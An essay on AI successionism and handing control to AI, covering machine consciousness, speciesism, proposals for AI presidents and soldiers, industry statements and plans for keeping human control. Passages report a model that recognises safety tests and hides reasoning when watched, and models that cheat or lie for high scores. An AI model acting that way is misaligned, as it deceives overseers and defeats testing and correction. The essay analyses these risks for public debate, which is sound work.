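Shiller's argument depends completely on the successors being conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined "a Disneyland without children", a society full of economic and technological marvels in which no being is conscious or has any welfare that matters, so the marvels would benefit nobody.

In a thought experiment, either of two machine civilizations might replace humanity. In both, machines build cities on a thousand planets, compose music and hold funerals for lost ships. When asked whether they are glad to exist, they say yes in the same words. The machines in one civilization really feel glad, while those in the other work differently inside and have no experiences.

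| Argument | If the machines have experiences | If they have none |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's descendants | They are our descendants | They are equally our descendants, because they inherited the same behavior |
| Progress toward greater intelligence | A success | The same success |
| Faggella's worthy successor | They may qualify | They don't qualify |
| Shiller's greater well-being | Better than a human world, if their lives are good enough | Far worse, because nobody has any well-being |
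| Attachment to particular people and ways of life | A loss, though others may be happy | A loss that benefits nobody |

Anyone who thinks it matters enormously which of these civilizations replaces us should hesitate to rely on descent or progress alone. A defender of the unconscious civilization could point out that some philosophers think an agent with lasting goals could matter morally without any experiences, because events could still frustrate its goals. The machines might also be useful to others, for instance by protecting conscious animals or working out how to create new conscious beings. But a civilization valuable only because it might one day create conscious beings is a poor replacement for one that already contains billions of people.

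Asking the machines whether they feel anything would not help, because both civilizations in the example would give the same answers. Machines that learned from human writing would know how people talk about joy and grief whether or not they felt either.

Experts disagree about what to look for instead. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation may not be enough. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but would become more plausible as AI became more like a brain or a living thing. Schwitzgebel doubts that self-maintenance, one feature of living things, is necessary for consciousness, and he gives a minimal example suggesting that AI could maintain itself anyway. Shiller, by contrast with Seth, sees considerable pressure to conclude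 that if artificial neurons could do everything ours do, the resulting beings would have experiences like ours. He admits that it is very reasonable to think we could never know.

Nobody knows how likely machines are to be conscious or to suffer, but this uncertainty doesn't necessarily favor humans if we compare only expected total well-being. Suppose again that a machine civilization would contain twenty times as much well-being as ours if it were conscious, but that the chance of this is only 10%. Its expected well-being is then twice ours, so someone who maximizes expected value would choose it, despite a 90% chance that nobody conscious would be left. If there is also a 10% chance that the machines would be conscious but would suffer as intensely as the happy ones would flourish, the expected value falls to zero, and the same person would choose the human world.

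It would be better to learn more about consciousness first, because replacement might be impossible to undo and the delay would be relatively short. If a machine civilization could last a billion years, waiting a thousand years would take up one millionth of that time. Waiting is riskier if humanity is likely to destroy itself in the meantime, so *Why I am not a successionist* makes an exception for near-certain extinction.

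### Siding with our own species

Suppose we knew the machines were conscious and happy. Someone who still preferred a human future might be accused of speciesism, an unfair bias toward one's own species. Samuel recalls that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of this in 2015, when Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Someone making this accusation can ask why it is all right to prefer our own species when we would condemn a person for preferring people of their own race.

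The philosopher Bernard Williams answered this question in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, which *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends. Williams agrees that humans have no special rank in the universe, but he thinks nothing else has one either. When we put humans first, we need only mean that they matter more to us, which is unsurprising because our ethics comes from us.

People who say that rationality or consciousness matters, rather than species, also have to explain why. If their reason is that humans value those qualities, the same reason applies to being human, which humans also value. If they think those qualities are better regardless of what anyone values, they are assuming that value exists independently of anyone's preferences.

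Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, objected that a racist could say the same thing, that race simply matters to him. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work. Racists usually give excuses, such as false claims about intelligence, while "It's a human being" works as a reason on its own. Williams accepted that this difference doesn't prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice, and Savulescu's objection still has force, because a racist who dropped the excuses and appealed to bare loyalty would be no better. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, adds that someone who denies that humans matter more can also be speaking from a human point of view. Williams therefore shows that siding with humanity makes sense, but not that everyone has to do it.

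Williams tested the idea by imagining aliens who are cleverer and better than us, and who conclude that the universe would be improved if we were gone. He suspected that people who care only about qualities like rationality might collaborate with them. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). That article, which defends research on animals, argues that truly moral aliens would recognize humans as fellow moral agents and would not experiment on them. This is a problem for Faggella, because an AI willing to push us aside against our wishes would give us reason to doubt that it was worthy.

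Loyalty to humanity has limits too. Williams compared it to the loyalty of a cultural group that resists being absorbed by another, and he knew that such loyalties often come with lies and violence. Parents may feed their own children first, but that doesn't entitle them to harm the neighbors' children. Likewise, a right to refuse replacement by conscious machines would not include a right to enslave or torture them. Grau allows that a nonhuman could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than ours.

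It is also unclear which humans we should be loyal to. Samuel points out that our species has always changed. Farming reshaped our jaws, for example, and algorithms now direct our attention. She rejects successionism, but she thinks a humanism that defends only humans as they are today gives us no way to decide which changes to welcome. She calls for a new humanism that would let us decide.

### Terms both sides might accept

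Defenders and critics of succession agree on more than their language suggests. Shiller opposes forced replacement, and Faggella doesn't want an unconscious successor. Critics such as Samuel accept that humans will change a great deal over thousands of years. Many people on both sides could probably accept a future in which machines did most of the thinking and held most of the universe's resources, on four conditions:

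- Living people agree to it freely, with a real chance to refuse.
- There is strong evidence that the machines are conscious and that their lives are good.
- Humans who want to continue can raise children, govern themselves and keep enough land and energy to live well.
- The change goes slowly enough for people to stop it if one of the other conditions fails.

Forethought describes a bargain that would largely meet the third condition. Current values would govern the region of space around us, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if humans kept a million, they would be using at most 0.001% of them. Shiller's argument from scarce resources is much weaker on that scale than on a crowded Earth.

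Someone would still have to enforce the bargain, and Moravec's plan for humans to live as pensioners on Earth while machines went unrestricted in space had the same weakness. A strict maximizer would also want the million stars left to humans, and someone who believes that human purposes should shape the whole future would not agree to give up the rest.

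## What AI developers and their critics say about handing over control

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that some critics of successionism confused it with support for handover. He finds handover plausible but rejects successionism, which he defines as wanting AI to take over even if it kills people or tramples on their interests. This narrow definition excludes Shiller's voluntary replacement. Distinguishing support for handover from successionism is still useful, because supporters of a handover would want to reverse it if it turned out badly for people, while many successionists would not.

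Alexander thinks the idea of AI rulers sounds worse than it is because many people see the state as the expression of a nation, whose leader should be one of its own. He prefers to see it as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. He argues that a city would use robots to collect trash if they did it more safely than people, and he sees no reason to make an exception for legislators or presidents. He describes five possible handovers, from weakest to strongest.

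### Loyal soldiers and an elected machine

The weakest proposal is Alexander's suggestion to build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself, rather than to any person or group. It is meant to prevent the kind of coup that Forethought describes, in which a leader with AI no longer needs other people's cooperation. If military AI obeyed the president, the president could stage a coup at any time, and requiring the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve every order as well would still let those few people seize power together. Alexander also imagines requiring 51% of voters to approve each order with private digital keys, but doubts that anyone would set this up. He argues that democracies already depend on what their soldiers believe, so relying on the loyalty of AI soldiers would be familiar, only "more final".

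He calls this "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which long considered itself the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, each time claiming to protect it. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election, or a parliament legally postponed one during a war, AI soldiers would also have to decide what loyalty to democracy required, and nobody could overrule them.

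In a stronger proposal, Alexander imagines that Americans have amended their constitution so that an AI can run for president. In the 2028 election, a perfectly aligned "Claude 10" runs against four well-known politicians. It can't lie, wants nothing for itself, and consults others when they know better. Its policies are also closer to the reader's views than any other candidate's are. Alexander asks whether the reader would vote for it. He expects most people to insist that it must have some hidden flaw. He replies that human politicians have serious flaws too, and that voters who want competence and decency should not care what a candidate is made of.

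He is right to compare the machine with real politicians rather than ideal ones. But the example assumes that the machine is perfectly aligned, and a real voter would most need to find out whether it is.

### What people would give up

Some critics would object to handing control even to a perfect machine, because people would no longer govern themselves. Dean Ball makes this case in *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture that OpenAI published on its site with a note that the views are his. He argues that citizens don't lose their standing because a neighbor has better judgment, so they should not lose it to a more intelligent machine either.

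Alexander could answer that people who elect an AI president are governing themselves. That is a good answer as long as they can vote the AI out four years later and understand its decisions well enough to know whether they should. Otherwise they rule in name only, like Kokotajlo's child king.

A handover might also be impossible to reverse. A human army can outgrow its mistakes because soldiers retire and younger ones bring different beliefs, but AI soldiers could keep the same values for centuries. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to aligned, well-tested AI systems that keep thinking about ethics and change their values as they learn. Such systems could correct today's moral errors, but after the handover they might adopt values that people had never tested.

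The most serious problem is how to check alignment at all. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra could tell that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. Repeating similar tests helps much less than it would if Astra's chance of recognizing each one were independent, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize others like it. If the chances were independent, ten tests would almost certainly include at least one that Astra mistook for real use.

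Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

People who discover a fault before a handover can retrain the system or switch it off. Afterward, they might need help from the machines they suspect, because those machines would run the investigations and command the army. Alexander's proposals therefore depend on strong evidence of alignment before the handover, and nobody yet knows how to get it.

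### The "silent consensus" and the denials

Ball's title refers to what he sees as the industry's private expectation that human primacy will end. He doesn't allege a secret plan. He says some people in the industry welcome this future, while others hate it but can't think of a believable alternative. He told Axios that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

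Ball knows the industry well, but he names nobody and cites no survey. He also treats silence as a sign that people hold the view, which makes his claim hard to disprove. An anonymous poll of company staff would be better evidence.

Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarizes a report that Axios published on November 25, 2026. Axios's sources said that some Anthropic employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed people would and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said that it trains Claude to preserve human control.

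Amodei replied the same day that handing government to AI was "a terrible idea" and that he had never supported it. Since ancient Greece, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He would reject autocracy even if that were true, and he rejects rule by AI for the same reason. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favors automating.

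The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he didn't address two earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would "be the leaders" and give orders to humans and other AIs. In February 2026 he said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Neither remark contradicts his denial, because the first is a prediction and the second could easily concern particular tasks. But his distinction between delegating tasks to AI and letting it govern is hard to maintain. A court might let AI summarize the evidence, then draft the rulings, then recommend the sentences. Each of these is a task, but if the judge approves them all without understanding them, AI effectively controls the court.

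Other leaders' statements also mix predictions with wishes. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of society, but Nash quotes him in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* as finding it hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Elon Musk has said for years that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", and Altman has said he doesn't want to be one. Musk's comparison sounds like Butler's domesticated humans, but NDTV Profit reads it as a warning because Musk also supports linking brains to computers to help people keep an advantage.

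| Person | Will people stay in control? | Should they? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Predicted in 2024 that AI systems would be the leaders | Yes, through democratic government |
| Wang | Finds it hard to imagine | Yes |
| Musk | Expects people to become like pets | Wants people to keep an advantage |
| Altman | Perhaps not, unless limits apply to AI | Yes |
| Ball | Finds it hard to describe how | Yes |

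The denials don't refute Ball, because he claims that people in the industry expect human primacy to end, not that they all want it to. Wang's two statements fit Ball's description almost exactly.

The denials are also weak evidence of what the companies want, because a company has good reasons to deny favoring handover whatever its leaders believe. Amodei was writing a week after Anthropic's stock market debut. Rival companies privately worried that talk of giving up control would increase political opposition to AI, and their attacks on the idea also make Anthropic look bad. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

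Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has also rejected the silent consensus. But he hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that "we trust more than ourselves" to do it well, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. He thinks this is much easier than directly aligning a system smarter than humans. It is consistent to want people to govern while machines do the safety research, but people would then rely on machines to assess whether other machines were safe, and so would have handed over much of the checking their control depends on.

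### Plans for keeping control

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, wants people to remain in charge with help from AI. Under his plan, trusted systems would monitor the others and stay more capable than any misaligned ones, which would never become strong enough to endanger the world. He doesn't expect this to happen on the current path. His earlier *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argued that companies would have a commercial reason to make AI safe, but that markets and institutions might adapt too slowly. His plan appears to require limiting the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to do that.

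On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the leading developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each one, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to make Alexander's AI president safe for self-government.

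They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave two such words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was, in effect, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

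Perplexity is an awkward basis for a limit because it compares a model with a text, which doesn't show how far the model exceeds people. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who suggested it, has conceded that it is hard to compare across companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. But Altman and Brockman want to combine it with other tests.

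OpenAI's proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI can get leaves the hardest details open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that can be raised later still applies until then. But it will restrain companies very little if they decide when to raise it.

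Amodei had published a stricter proposal a few hours earlier. He wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Only four to six large improvements a year could then feed back into research, though progress could still be very fast.

### Is not building it the only alternative?

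Zvi Mowshowitz thinks none of these plans is a real alternative to handover. Except for not building superintelligence, he thinks every other plan he has seen would either lead to something worse or soon fail. He believes most company leaders know that people don't want a handover, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that someone will work it out later.

He argues that if there were many superintelligences, companies and countries that waited for human approval would lose to those that didn't. If there were only one, it could keep the peace and prevent anyone from building a rival. *ai 161 part 2 every debate on ai*, one of Mowshowitz's earlier roundups, includes a description of such a world, where people have a lot of freedom within firm boundaries that the AI enforces. The person describing it finds it attractive but wouldn't call it human control.

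*What Success Might Look Like* offers a counterexample. In it, Alice runs a company with a superintelligent AI in an economy full of other such AIs. The AIs follow instructions, so Alice controls her company and people control their society. The essay makes human control easier to imagine, but it deliberately doesn't explain how to reach such a world. Mowshowitz mainly doubts whether this world would last once Alice's competitors stopped giving their AIs instructions.

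OpenAI proposes a middle course in which people build machines somewhat more capable than themselves and stop before the gap becomes too large. This might avoid the dilemma, but it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to tell an allowed model from a forbidden one that was only slightly better, and every developer would have a reason to train up to the limit. A ban on all training above a much lower level might be easier to check.

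If competition would defeat human control after superintelligence exists, it might also defeat an agreement not to build it. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman considers every proposal for keeping people in control flawed, including a pause. But an agreement made now would be easier to enforce than human control later, because it would mainly have to restrain a few companies with enormous data centers. Once superintelligence was cheap and widespread, governments would have to restrain nearly every business and army in the world.

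Mowshowitz argues by elimination, so a single good plan would defeat his argument, and he says he would welcome one. But delay could make handover more likely even if nobody chooses it in advance. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* explains that a company might hand control to its AI in an emergency, because waiting for human approval would make the AI too slow to stop a rogue system or a rival about to create one. It suggests the AI might then slow progress down within weeks, since an aligned system would also treat the pace as dangerous. That would be better than a continued race, but it would depend on a hurried alignment test.

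### What the companies are building

Pachocki wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. He thinks the plans could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will.

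The same companies are automating their own research. Amodei doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Anthropic has also told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next. Both statements can be true if people keep supervising the work, but faster development makes supervision harder.

OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But in 2025 it revised its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released Astra after testers said they could not tell whether it was safe.

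OpenAI and Anthropic mainly blame competition. A developer that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't, and OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Altman as saying that preventing a gradual handover requires dealing with this pressure. Amodei also cites the large benefits of automation, and he distinguishes letting AI do a task from letting it govern. Altman and Brockman see AI that gives people more power as a reason both to keep building and to set limits.

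Some critics think developers' warnings are a commercial tactic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would help it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders were sincere. Altman's record also suggests sincerity, at least about the danger. In 2015, long before ChatGPT, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. He still went on to try to build it, so even a sincere warning is a poor guide to what a developer will do.

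Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says Anthropic risked its future by refusing to let the military use its models in autonomous weapons. These decisions show that the companies will accept some losses for safety or principle, but they were temporary or limited, and both companies are still trying to build more capable systems.

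Competition explains much of the gap between what AI companies say and what they do, but any company could excuse almost anything by pointing to the others. If competition is the main reason, the companies should support strict rules that bind all of them equally, even if the current leader would lose its advantage. Their responses to specific laws will show their intentions better than another statement in favor of human control.
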